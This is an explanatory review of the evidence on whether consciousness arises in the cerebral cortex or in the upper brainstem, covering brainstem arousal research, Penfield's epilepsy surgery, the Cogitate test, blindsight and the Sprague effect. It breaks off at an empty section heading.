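# Is consciousness based in the cortex or below it? The evidence, and what each answer implies for animals and machines

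## What does it mean to place consciousness in the cortex or below it?

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Most neuroscientists who study consciousness favour the cortical account, in which experience arises in the cortex or in loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure near the brain's centre that passes sensory signals upward. A minority favour the subcortical account, in which older structures beneath the cortex, chiefly the upper brainstem, are enough for basic experience, and the cortex enriches it. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* reports that the cortical account still dominates the field, but a growing number of researchers take the subcortical account seriously.

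The answer bears on who or what can suffer. Fish have no cortex, and some children are born with almost none. Computers have neither a cortex nor a brainstem, so whether they can suffer depends on why that tissue matters for consciousness.

### Experience, wakefulness, self-awareness and report

In this debate, consciousness means having any experience at all, however simple. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) defines it as the condition that any experience presupposes. An itch counts, and so does a vague unease or a half-formed urge to move. Merker, a Swedish neuroscientist and a leading defender of the subcortical account, borrows a "scale of sentience" from Indian tradition. The scale runs from "This" to "So this is I who am affected by this which is so," and a creature that never got past the first level would still be conscious.

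Self-awareness belongs at the top of that scale. Even people have it only some of the time. Someone absorbed in a piece of music is still conscious but has stopped thinking about themselves. Solms and Panksepp (2012), in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, write that an animal can feel happy or sad without being able to recognise that it does. They also match levels of consciousness to levels of the brain, placing unthinking experience in the upper brainstem and reflection on one's own experience in the cortex. This mapping is a hypothesis, and a defender of the cortical account can accept the levels of consciousness while denying that the lowest one is based in the brainstem.

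Wakefulness is also distinct from consciousness. Berlucchi and Marzi (2019), in *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, describe patients in the vegetative state, who go through irregular cycles of sleep and waking, opening and closing their eyes, but show no sign of awareness of themselves or their surroundings. People can also be conscious while asleep, when they dream. By the estimates Berlucchi and Marzi cite, dreams fill about 80% of REM sleep (the stage with rapid eye movements) and half of non-REM sleep, so a sleeper is unconscious for only about 44% of the night. Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022), in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, call wakefulness a necessary prerequisite for consciousness, which cannot be quite right if dreams are experiences. But they mainly contrast wakefulness with coma, from which patients cannot be roused, and the claim is much safer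 if read that way. The term "arousal" is also ambiguous. Neurologists usually use it to mean wakefulness, while *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) uses "basic arousal" for the simplest kind of experience.

People can also be conscious without being able to report it. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the pons, a part of the brainstem, cuts the pathways that carry commands to the muscles. The patient cannot speak or move the limbs but remains fully aware, and may be able to communicate by blinking or looking up and down. Doctors have wrongly judged some of these patients unconscious because their eyes were paralysed too. Berlucchi and Marzi note that a few patients who could not move at all have revealed their awareness by changing their brain activity on command. Coppola (2023) points out in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*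 that behaviour suggests experience without guaranteeing it, and that experience may be present even when behaviour is absent.

Relying on people's reports also complicates laboratory work. When volunteers rate how clearly they saw something, some of the brain activity that accompanies "I saw it" may come from making the rating rather than from seeing. Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*, discuss this "report confound" as one of the main obstacles to locating consciousness. Infants and animals can't report their experience at all, so both camps have to infer it from behaviour and anatomy, and much of their disagreement is about how much they can infer this way.

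### The brain from bottom to top

The structures that matter for the argument, starting from the spinal cord and moving up:

- The lower brainstem (the medulla and the pons) helps to control breathing and circulation. A loose mesh of cells called the reticular formation runs through it and on into the midbrain, and some of these cells send long fibres upward that keep the rest of the brain awake.
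- The midbrain is the top of the brainstem proper. In its layered roof, the superior colliculus, maps of what an animal sees, hears and feels on its skin lie one above another, and the colliculus uses them to turn the eyes, head and body towards a target. Deeper down is the periaqueductal grey. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, summarise its part in pain, in calls and cries, and in defensive behaviour: stimulating one side of it typically produces flight, and stimulating another produces freezing.
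- The hypothalamus, just above and in front of the midbrain, coordinates behaviour that serves a need. Merker's list runs through exploring, foraging, eating, defence, aggression, sex, social life and parenting.
- The thalamus relays sensory signals to the cortex. The cortex also sends signals back, and *Windows to Consciousness* describes the result as a continuous two-way loop.
- The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep inside the cerebral hemispheres. They form loops with the cortex that, according to *Different diseases, same circuits*, support thinking, movement and emotion.
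- The cortex covers all of this. It makes up about three quarters of the human brain's mass and is responsible for language, abstract thought and reflection on oneself.

The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has little part in the dispute. Most researchers think it contributes nothing directly to experience, although Coppola found repeated differences in the cerebellum across imaging studies that compare conscious with unconscious people and look beyond the cortex.

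The subcortical account usually concerns the upper brainstem, although "subcortical" could refer to everything on the list except the cortex. In this literature, "upper brainstem" means the midbrain together with the hypothalamus and other structures at the base of the forebrain. Merker defines it as extending from the roof of the midbrain to the lower part of the region that holds the hypothalamus. Older authors also included parts of the thalamus, which matters when interpreting their evidence.

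### Four ways to wire a conscious brain

Merker sets out four arrangements that could underlie the conscious state. They differ in where the brain integrates scattered information into a single state of experience.

1. Integration happens within the cortex alone, through the connections between one cortical area and another.
2. Integration happens in the cortex, but the signals travel through a relay below it, most plausibly the thalamus. Merker still classes this as a cortical view, since the relay only carries the traffic.
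3. A system in the brainstem works together with the cortex and supplies an essential component of consciousness that the cortex does not have.
4. The brainstem supports basic consciousness alone.

The cortical account covers both arrangements in which the cortex does the integrating, while the subcortical account requires the brainstem to support consciousness alone. A partnership between brainstem and cortex fits neither label well, because it means the cortex is not sufficient but gives no reason to expect any experience in a brain that has lost its cortex. Merker applies the partnership to an intact brain, and the brainstem-only arrangement to a person or animal whose cortex is missing.

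The effects of brain damage could decide between these options. If the cortex integrates through the thalamus, destroying the thalamus should end experience, but if it integrates through direct links between cortical areas, experience might survive. Removing the entire cortex should end experience unless the brainstem can support it alone. Much of the argument therefore concerns hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are destroyed before birth.

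Damage to the brainstem is much less help in telling the four arrangements apart. Merker's diagram of each one includes the same arrows from brainstem to cortex, which represent the activation the cortex needs to work normally while awake. Disabling the brainstem should therefore end consciousness in all four cases.

### Enabling an experience and producing it

An enabling condition for consciousness is something experience needs in order to occur but that is not part of what produces it. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, give the beating heart as an example, since there is no experience without oxygenated blood. They then list activity in the midbrain reticular formation and other brainstem nuclei. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021) also compares the brainstem's arousal systems to blood flow.

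Everyone in the dispute agrees that consciousness depends on the brainstem. Grady and colleagues conclude from a century of experiments and clinical cases that the upper brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single small lesion can cause coma. Berlucchi and Marzi report that even researchers who insist there is no consciousness without a cortex concede that the cortex cannot sustain it without help from below. Researchers disagree about whether the brainstem provides anything beyond that help.

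*Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* (2014) offers a thought experiment for telling the activity that constitutes an experience from the conditions that merely enable it. In real brains, that activity never arises without its prerequisites. But if it somehow did, and the experience would be unchanged, then whatever was missing had only been a prerequisite. For example, surgeons might silence the brainstem completely while artificially keeping the cortex in its normal waking activity. On the cortical account, the patient would go on seeing and feeling, while on the subcortical account, the patient would experience nothing despite the cortical activity. No one can perform this operation, but it shows what the two accounts disagree about, which the power-supply metaphor alone does not.

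The standard term for what researchers are looking for, the "neural correlates of consciousness", can also mislead. Tononi and Koch define these as the minimal mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for a given experience under constant background conditions, so the result depends on what counts as background. Suppose an experiment compares trials in which a volunteer sees a face with trials in which the same volunteer, equally awake, misses it. The brainstem's arousal systems may be doing much the same thing in both, so they drop out of the comparison, and what remains will tend to be cortical. This is a good way to find out what makes the difference between seeing a face and missing it, but a poor way to find out whether the brainstem produces experience as such. Comparing whole states, such as waking and deep anaesthesia, does let brainstem activity vary, but almost everything else varies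 too, which makes the brainstem's role hard to isolate.

### 1949: the brainstem wakes the cortex

Until the late 1940s, Merker writes, researchers widely assumed that the cortex controlled its own sleep and waking, although experiments by the physiologist Frédéric Bremer had already given reasons to doubt it. When Bremer cut through the midbrain of cats, their electroencephalogram (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical rhythms, settled into the slow synchronised waves of sleep. A cut further down, between the brainstem and the spinal cord, left the normal cycle of sleep and waking intact. Bremer thought that signals from the senses keep the brain awake, and that the higher cut had blocked most of them.

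Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun stimulated the midbrain reticular formation of anaesthetised cats partly by accident. As *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* recounts, they had meant to stimulate a bundle of fibres from the cerebellum that passes through it, to study how the bundle inhibits the motor cortex. The cats' EEG showed large, slow waves before the stimulation. When the current came on, the fast, low-amplitude rhythms of an alert animal replaced these waves in every region of the cortex. With stronger stimulation, the change outlasted the current.

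The two men then traced the effect's route. They could produce it from a zone that stretched from the medulla up to the thalamus. Destroying the core of the midbrain abolished the effect, but destroying the sides and underside, where the main sensory pathways run, did not. The waking influence was therefore not simply sensation reaching the cortex through those pathways, and they proposed a separate system, soon known as the ascending reticular activating system. In further experiments, Magoun and collaborators damaged its upward projections in cats and macaques, which left the animals comatose.

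Grady and colleagues point out that the stimulation was crude, with high voltages applied across large parts of the brainstem at 50 to 300 pulses a second, far faster than most brainstem cells ever fire. Researchers have since replaced the idea of a single diffuse system with that of a collection of distinct cell groups. The core finding has still held up, and according to Marshall (2024), in *Horace Winchell Magoun*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, it became accepted knowledge.

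Moruzzi and Magoun measured activation of the cortex in anaesthetised cats. Every arrangement in Merker's diagram includes that activation, so their finding doesn't settle where consciousness is based. Sal-Sarria and colleagues cite the 1949 paper for the claim that the brain basis of consciousness was largely understood by the middle of the last century. This seems too strong. Researchers were starting to understand the brain basis of wakefulness, and even people close to the work saw that this didn't fully explain consciousness. The neurosurgeon French, who collaborated with Magoun, studied patients with prolonged loss of consciousness and noticed that some had brief spells with their eyes open but showed no evidence of awareness. French advised against calling the reticular system a centre of consciousness, or even of wakefulness, because it acts only through its influence on other structures.

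### 1954: Penfield and Jasper's patients

The bolder proposal came from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who treated severe epilepsy by removing the cortex where seizures began. They used only local anaesthetic, so patients were awake and talked while the surgeons touched the exposed cortex with an electrode to find the areas they had to spare. The patients kept talking during the removal. Penfield and Jasper's 1954 book, *Epilepsy and the Functional Anatomy of the Human Brain*, draws on 750 such operations.

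They were struck that removing even large areas of cortex never interrupted a patient's consciousness, even at the moment of removal. Patients who had an entire hemisphere removed lost certain abilities and certain kinds of information but remained conscious.

These operations are strong evidence against any theory that puts consciousness in one particular patch of one hemisphere, but they leave open the possibility that it needs some sufficient amount of cortex, wherever that happens to be. Merker combines the removals from three patients in a single drawing, and together they cover a great deal of cortex. But two of the patients lost tissue at the back of the right hemisphere and one at the front of the left, and each kept the matching area on the other side, as well as most of the cortex elsewhere. Merker acknowledges that massive damage to both hemispheres in adults typically leads to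 a vegetative state, but replies that such damage also disrupts the many brainstem mechanisms that normally receive signals from the cortex, so it doesn't prove that consciousness is based in the cortex.

Penfield and Jasper's other main evidence came from seizures. The surgeons set their current to avoid triggering any, but over hundreds of operations they accidentally triggered every kind except the absence seizure, whose full electrical pattern never appeared when they stimulated the cortex.

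In an absence seizure, the patient's face goes blank without warning during some ordinary activity, and they stop responding. They usually stay upright and may carry on automatically with what they were doing, sometimes even speaking. A few seconds later they pick up where they left off, with no memory of the gap. In the purest cases, the seizure is little more than a lapse of consciousness. During the seizure, the EEG shows a spike followed by a slow wave, three times a second. This pattern appears in both hemispheres at once, from the first abnormal spike.

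Penfield and Jasper reasoned that a disturbance that starts and stops on both sides of the brain at once probably comes from a central place with equal access to both hemispheres. Because the disturbance switches off consciousness and little else, they concluded that this place must have a special role in consciousness. Jasper and a co-worker had also evoked the pattern in cats by stimulating the midline of the thalamus, which supported a central origin. The automatic speech suggested that the cortex could go on doing organised work while the patient was apparently unconscious.

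This argument has several weaknesses. Stimulating one spot of cortex with an electrode may be a poor way to start a discharge that involves both hemispheres. Wherever the discharge begins, it sweeps across the cortex, and consciousness might lapse because of what happens there. The cat result implicates the thalamus, which is about as consistent with a cortex that integrates through a thalamic relay as with a brainstem centre. A patient who remembers nothing of a seizure may still have been conscious during it. Berlucchi and Marzi allow that some minimal consciousness may persist in at least some of these seizures. Merker accepts that modern methods have qualified the original account, but maintains that the upper brainstem is still implicated. On balance, the seizures are good evidence that consciousness depends on something that coordinates the two hemispheres, but they are only suggestive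 about whether experience happens in whatever does the coordinating.

From all this, Penfield and Jasper inferred that the brain completes its highest integration below the cortex, in a central system in the upper brainstem. This system draws together the results the cortex sends down to it and organises voluntary action. They called it the centrencephalic system and left its anatomy rather vague, though they included the midbrain reticular formation and the parts of the thalamus that serve no single sense. In a passage quoted in *Penfield’s Prediction*, Penfield excludes the specific sensory pathways, such as the one that carries vision through the thalamus to the back of the brain, and includes only circuits that relate the cortex of the two hemispheres to each other.

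In their view, the system was below the cortex anatomically but above it functionally. Merker explains this by distinguishing being higher in sophistication from being higher in control. The cortex is more sophisticated, but when fear or hunger overrides a deliberate effort of will, a less sophisticated mechanism is higher in control.

Penfield and Jasper held that their system normally works only by employing various cortical areas, and they explicitly denied that it "functions by itself alone, independent of the cortex". In terms of Merker's diagram, they believed in the partnership. They also meant more by consciousness than bare experience. Penfield's description of it, which *The Pavlovian interpretation of speech and aphasia* quotes, includes thinking, knowing, focusing attention and planning action. The claim that the brainstem can support simple experience with no cortex at all is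 later and more radical.

*A little history goes a long way* (2020) treats Penfield's operations as compelling evidence for the opposite view, that consciousness is based in the cortex, because patients reported experiences when he stimulated it. Most neurologists and neurosurgeons of the time also favored the cortex. Berlucchi and Marzi recall a comparison from the period in which the brainstem's reticular system had about as much of a role in the mind as the janitors who warm up the classrooms have in a university.

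## Why do most researchers place consciousness in the cortex?

Most of the evidence for the cortical account comes from vision. Much of it comes from comparing brain activity when someone sees a faint picture with activity when they miss it, and the differences are mainly in the cortex. Other evidence comes from patients with damage to the visual cortex, some of whom respond correctly to things they deny seeing.

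### From the eye to the cortex and back

Signals from the retina travel through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. In humans they arrive 55 to 70 milliseconds after a picture appears, according to *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*. From V1 they spread forward to the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes.

The neuroscientists Lamme and Roelfsema pooled 48 studies of how quickly different cortical areas respond to a sudden image. According to *Measuring unconscious cognition*, their analysis showed that this first pass reaches most of the cortex within about 150 milliseconds, including the areas at the front that control movement. Each cell has only about 10 milliseconds to pass the signal on, roughly the gap between two of its spikes, so it has almost no time to receive signals back from later areas. Lamme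 and Roelfsema therefore called the first pass a "fast feedforward sweep" and argued that its leading edge carries essentially no feedback from elsewhere in the cortex.

Areas further along the route then send signals back to earlier ones, creating a two-way exchange that researchers call recurrent processing. Lamme holds that visual awareness depends on it. *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?* summarises the support for this view: when experimenters disrupt the feedback but spare the forward sweep, people don't become aware of the picture. Experimenters can do this with backward masking, in which a second image quickly follows the first and hides it, or by applying a magnetic pulse to V1 through the skull, timed to interfere with the returning signals.

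If this is right, signals from a picture can pass through most of the cortex before the person sees anything. Defenders of the cortical account therefore claim only that some particular kind of cortical activity is conscious.

The evidence on timing does not fit the feedback theory neatly. *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* (2020) tested the prediction that late magnetic pulses would suppress conscious perception, and found that conscious perception also depended critically on the early activity. A defender of the theory can reply that the early activity only enables consciousness, since feedback requires a signal to have arrived first. The 2020 paper argues that the distinction between enabling conscious processing and constituting it is difficult to maintain. Defenders of the cortical account rely on the same distinction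 when they call the brainstem a power supply, so that claim faces the same difficulty.

### Recording and stimulating the human brain

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the skulls of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and many of these patients volunteer for experiments. The electrodes pick up much weaker and more local signals than sensors on the scalp can. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews 37 articles based on such recordings, and several report results that fit the sequence of an unconscious sweep followed by further activity. In one experiment, ten patients looked at written words that were either visible or hidden by a mask. The occipital and temporal cortex responded early to both, but from about 200 milliseconds the response to the visible words was stronger. In another, with 14 patients, experimenters made a picture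 vanish from awareness by flashing a different picture to one eye. Cells in the medial temporal lobe that responded to a particular picture did so only when the patient saw it.

These patients were reporting what they saw, so the report confound applies. To address it, researchers showed 29 patients faces so faint that the patients often missed them. At first the patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face, and the researchers used the brain recordings to train a computer program to tell "seen" from "unseen". Later the patients just watched faces at two strengths. The program could tell the stronger faces from the weaker ones using recordings from the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not from the parietal or frontal lobes. This is good evidence that the visual cortex does more than prepare a report, but weaker evidence against a role for the frontal lobes,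 because electrodes that average over many cells can miss a signal carried by a few.

Some results also show the limits of what cortical activity can explain. When each eye sees a different picture, people's experience alternates between the two, and cells in the visual cortex and medial temporal lobe can signal the coming picture more than a second before the person reports the change. The auditory cortex still responds strongly to clicks in anaesthetised patients.

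The electrodes also sample the brain unevenly, because surgeons put them where seizures might start, which is usually in the cortex. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* acknowledges a "cortico-centric bias" and says the role of subcortical structures remains unclear. When researchers recorded from the thalamus in five patients, some thalamic nuclei responded differently to seen and unseen patterns as early as 200 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, and their activity drove activity in the prefrontal cortex rather than the reverse. This fits a version of the cortical account based on loops with the thalamus, but it also suggests that researchers may find more such differences below the cortex once they look there.

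Stimulating the cortex adds causal evidence. A small electric current applied to V1 makes people see a spot of light, called a phosphene. *Playing the electric light orchestra* reports that currents of 1 to 5 milliamps are enough. The spot's position matches the stimulated point on V1's map of the visual field, and the spot moves when the person moves their eyes.

Phosphenes show that someone can have a visual experience without any signal from the retina. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* infers that many of the subcortical steps in ordinary seeing may be unnecessary for the experience, unless feedback from the visual cortex to subcortical regions matters. This is a large exception, because the visual cortex sends direct connections to the superior colliculus, from some 17 visual areas in the cat by Merker's count. Stimulating V1 in a person with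 a working brainstem may therefore activate the brainstem too, so both accounts would predict phosphenes.

### The Cogitate test

Researchers who place consciousness in the cortex disagree most about which part of it matters. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its defenders expect phi to be highest in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it, a step called "ignition", and broadcasts it across a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex is especially important.

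The Cogitate consortium tested the two theories against each other. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the experiment and on what would count as failure, then left neutral teams to collect and analyse the data. The teams scanned 120 of the 256 participants with MRI, measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34, who were epilepsy patients.

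Participants watched clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. They pressed a button only for a few rare targets, so the researchers could concentrate on pictures that people saw but had no need to report. The theories made competing predictions about three things:

- **Where the brain represents what someone sees.** The electrodes let a computer program tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, where guessing would give 50%. Which way a face was pointing could be read from the back of the cortex, but not from the prefrontal electrodes. This was awkward for workspace theory, because participants could plainly see which way the faces pointed.
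- **How the brain keeps a picture in mind while it stays on the screen.** Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the cortex that lasted as long as the picture, and 25 of 657 electrodes there recorded it. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded this pattern in the main analysis.
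- **Which areas work together.** Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between early and later visual areas. The researchers found only brief synchrony, which Ferrante and colleagues consider the most direct challenge to the theory. On the measure they had agreed in advance, workspace theory's prediction failed too, although an exploratory measure did find the link it expected between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces and objects.

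Neither theory did well, and the consortium declined to name a winner. But the test couldn't have settled whether consciousness is based in the cortex or below it, because both theories centre on the cortex and every prediction concerned cortical areas. The participants were also awake throughout, so the comparisons couldn't show what the brainstem's arousal systems contribute. Even if one theory had passed every test, a defender of the subcortical account could have accepted the result as a description of how the cortex supplies the details of experience.

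*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson of the experiment is about the measurements, not the theories. A follow-up will still aim to test the same two theories, but in monkeys and mice, which allow more invasive recording (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

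### Blindsight

Brain damage is a more relevant test, because it can destroy part of the cortex and leave the structures below it intact. The best-known example is blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 respond to things in the part of their visual field where they say they are blind.

The most studied patient is known as GY. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed almost all of V1 in his left hemisphere, sparing a small part that serves the centre of vision. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, so GY lost his sight to the right, and he recalls walking into lamp-posts as a boy. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) describes a test in which experimenters flashed a bright spot, about as large as a thumbnail at arm's length, at different places in front of him. He consistently said he couldn't see it on his right, except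 near the centre and along the midline.

GY does much better when he has to guess. When asked which way a spot is moving across his blind field, he can be right almost every time. In another experiment, a black disc flashed during one of two short intervals, and he could often pick the correct interval while reporting no awareness of the disc.

Experimenters also tested whether he knows when he is right. In one study he bet a larger or smaller sum on each guess and kept the money if he was correct. Scientific American reports that he guessed correctly 70% of the time but made the larger bet only about half the time, almost at random. He would have earned the most by betting high every time. Perhaps he didn't know how well he was doing, although a cautious person might bet the same way.

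In a stricter test, GY had to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022) report in *The nature of blindsight* that he did no better than chance, although he succeeded when he could just name the direction. He could use the information to respond directly, but apparently not to follow a slightly more complicated rule.

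The signals behind these guesses reach the brain by routes that bypass V1. One runs from the retina to the superior colliculus and then through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Another goes through the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamus's main relay for vision. Two macaques with damage to V1 got worse at the tasks that reveal blindsight when researchers inhibited the pulvinar or blocked its input from the colliculus.

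The subcortical parts of the visual system still work well enough in patients like GY to guide accurate behaviour, but the patients report no experience. Many researchers infer that subcortical processing is not enough for experience, and that experience needs the cortex.

The argument has a gap even if we accept the reports. Both routes that bypass V1 continue to other parts of the visual cortex, including an area called MT or V5, which responds to motion and is active when GY detects movement in his blind field. Derrien and colleagues cite a study of 17 patients with V1 damage, in which every patient with blindsight still had connections between the lateral geniculate nucleus and MT. Blindsight therefore doesn't depend on the brainstem alone. If GY really has no experience of the moving spot, then a good deal of cortical processing is unconscious too. At most, it follows that seeing normally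 requires V1, or the feedback that reaches it.

### Could experience occur without report?

GY's denials are evidence against experience in his blind field only if he would report any experience he had there. Speaking, reflecting on what he has seen and deliberately choosing a button all depend heavily on the cortex. If the colliculus supported some faint visual experience that never reached those cortical systems, GY would still say he saw nothing.

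Psychologists have long known about this problem. *A little history goes a long way* describes a monkey called Helen, who had damage to the visual cortex on both sides and could still reach for things, but couldn't say what that was like. Lawrence Weiskrantz later gave patients "commentary keys" to press after each guess, to show whether they had seen anything. This method separated patients' ability to respond from their reports of experience, but it still relied on those reports.

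Experiments that don't ask for reports don't fully avoid the problem. Researchers may infer what someone sees from involuntary eye movements or pupil size, but they trust these signs because they match what people say in other experiments. Those comparisons would also leave out any experience that nobody could report.

The objection is fair, but if someone's sincere denial never counts against an experience, it's hard to say what would. One could use the same reasoning to attribute hidden experiences to the spinal cord, which also responds to touch without any report. GY is awake, cooperative and able to describe the left half of his visual field normally, so his denials deserve more weight than the silence of an infant or an animal. They are strong evidence that he, as a person, doesn't see the spot the way he sees things on his left, but much weaker evidence that there is no experience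 at all.

### Could blindsight be weak conscious vision?

Phillips argues instead that GY has conscious vision on his right, but that it is so poor and so unlike normal sight that he doesn't call it seeing. The argument uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from unreliable evidence.

Suppose the visual system produces a number on each trial. Noise makes the number vary even when nothing is there, and a stimulus raises its average. The person's sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the same with and without a stimulus in the simplest version of the theory. The person answers yes to "Did you see something?" only when the number exceeds a level called the criterion. Two people with the same sensitivity can therefore give very different answers if one has a stricter criterion.

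Suppose someone has a d′ of 1.5 and says yes only when the number is at least three standard deviations above the average for noise. They will report the stimulus on only about 7% of the trials where it appears. But if it appears in one of two intervals and they have to choose between them, they can pick the interval with the higher number and be right about 86% of the time. They would look like someone with blindsight even if all of those signals were faintly conscious.

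Some patients do describe an experience when given the chance. *Area V5* reports that GY was aware of fast, high-contrast movement and could identify its direction, but was neither aware of slow movement nor able to judge it. *Seeing without Seeing?* argues that most earlier studies were too crude because they asked only whether the patient had seen the stimulus. When one patient rated her awareness on a scale with several levels, she was accurate only on trials where she reported some experience. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient whose V1 was completely destroyed on one side and found that different ways of asking about awareness led to different conclusions.

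The main objection is that GY's measured sensitivity (d′) is higher when he chooses between alternatives than when he answers yes or no, even after the appropriate mathematical correction. A strict criterion changes how often someone says yes, but it shouldn't change d′. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same difference in two macaques with damage to V1 on one side, which answered by moving their eyes. The difference did not appear with faint stimuli on the monkeys' healthy side, so blindsight was not simply like seeing something dim.

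Phillips replies that blindsight patients also have unstable criteria, at least for stationary stimuli. A criterion that shifts from trial to trial makes yes-or-no answers noisier and lowers the sensitivity measured from them, but it does not affect choices between two intervals. This can explain the gap, but it requires a further assumption about why damage to V1 makes the criterion unstable. The facts about GY are also disputed. Yoshida and Isa describe his visual experience as completely abolished, which is hard to reconcile with his awareness of fast movement.

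There is good evidence that some patients have some experience, especially of movement, but nobody has shown that experience accompanies every correct guess. If Phillips is right that it always does, blindsight is no longer evidence that experience needs the cortex. It doesn't support the subcortical account either, because the faint experiences could depend on V5 and the other visual areas that survive. *Area V5* argues from GY's case that activity in V5 can sustain a crude experience of motion without V1.

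### The Sprague effect

The inference from blindsight also assumes that damage to the cortex leaves the brainstem working as before. In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague showed that this can be false. When Sprague removed the visual areas at the back of a cat's left hemisphere, the cat stopped responding to anything on its right and seemed permanently blind on that side. Sprague then removed the right superior colliculus, and the cat began to turn towards things on its right again. A small cut through the middle of the fibres that connect the two colliculi had the same effect.

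The explanation is the balance of signals reaching the left colliculus, which directs orienting to the right. It normally receives a great deal of input from the visual cortex on its own side, and inhibition from the substantia nigra, a midbrain structure that helps to control movement. Some of that inhibition crosses over from the right. Removing the left visual cortex takes away the cortical input but leaves the inhibition, so the left colliculus stops working even though it is undamaged. Either of the later operations reduces the inhibition, and the colliculus recovers part of its function.

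Later experiments fit this account. *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli* reports that destroying part of the substantia nigra on the opposite side also restores orienting. *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield by reversible deactivation* describes two cats that regained almost normal orienting while researchers temporarily silenced a small region of cortex in the intact hemisphere by cooling it. Part of the original loss therefore came from an imbalance between the two sides of the brain. Something similar may happen in people. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes an adult who had been ignoring everything on the left but recovered after a midbrain tumour apparently damaged the colliculus on one side.

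The effect supports Merker's point that cortical damage can also disrupt the brainstem. Merker concludes that researchers who overlook this will attribute too much to the cortex. *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* (2019) agrees that extensive damage to the visual cortex causes blindness partly by impairing intact circuits, chiefly the colliculus. Similarly, GY's missing experience might reflect a weakened colliculus as well as a missing V1. It is uncertain how far the comparison holds, because Sprague removed much more of the visual cortex than GY lost.

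The recovery is also limited. The cats could turn towards moving things and approach them, but they didn't regain the ability to tell visual patterns apart. Turning towards something also doesn't prove that the animal sees it. GY can respond to a moving spot while denying any experience of it, and the recovered cats may also have responded without experience but been unable to report this. The Sprague effect therefore weakens the argument that losing an experience after cortical damage proves the cortex produced it, but it doesn't show that the colliculus produces any experience.

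### From seeing to feeling

GY remained conscious throughout these experiments. He had lost part of what he could see, but not the capacity to have experiences. The cortical account can explain this because most of his cortex was intact. The subcortical account can also explain it, because on that account the cortex still supplies much of the detail in human experience, including most of what people see. The evidence from vision is strongest on the cortex's role in supplying this detail, which is where the two sides disagree least.

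Studies of other senses also implicate the cortex, although there are far fewer of them. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes an experiment with 30 patients who received faint electrical pulses to a nerve in the arm. Activity in the parietal operculum, a fold of cortex above the temporal lobe, best distinguished the pulses they felt from those they missed. But feeling a pulse on the arm still involves detecting something outside the brain, and it has little in common with being hungry or afraid.

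Some patients with damage to the visual cortex say that they don't see anything in the blind part of their visual field, but that they sense something there. Derrien and colleagues describe a scale that let patients choose "I felt something" as well as "I saw something". Half the patients in one group reported such sensations when a stimulus was present, even though they did no better than chance at detecting or identifying it. Researchers call this "blindsense" and still dispute whether it is real, partly because it is odd that someone could sense a stimulus reliably and fail a test of detecting it. If it is real, asking patients only about seeing can miss an experience that they don't regard as visual.

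Defenders of the subcortical account make their boldest claims about affect, or feelings such as pain, hunger and fear. They point to patients who still have feelings after losing cortical areas that other researchers consider essential for feeling. Their opponents cite evidence that pain depends on the cortex. Vision may be a poor guide to this dispute, because a brain could need V1 to see a face but not need any cortex to feel afraid.

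## Is the brainstem only a power supply?

A small injury to the brainstem can cause a coma, while people often stay conscious after losing large areas of cortex. The brainstem may help produce consciousness, but the same pattern would appear if it only powered the cortex, just as a screen can survive several cracks but goes dark when its power supply fails. To find out which is true, researchers need to know which deep structures matter and how they affect the rest of the brain.

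### Mapping the injuries that cause coma

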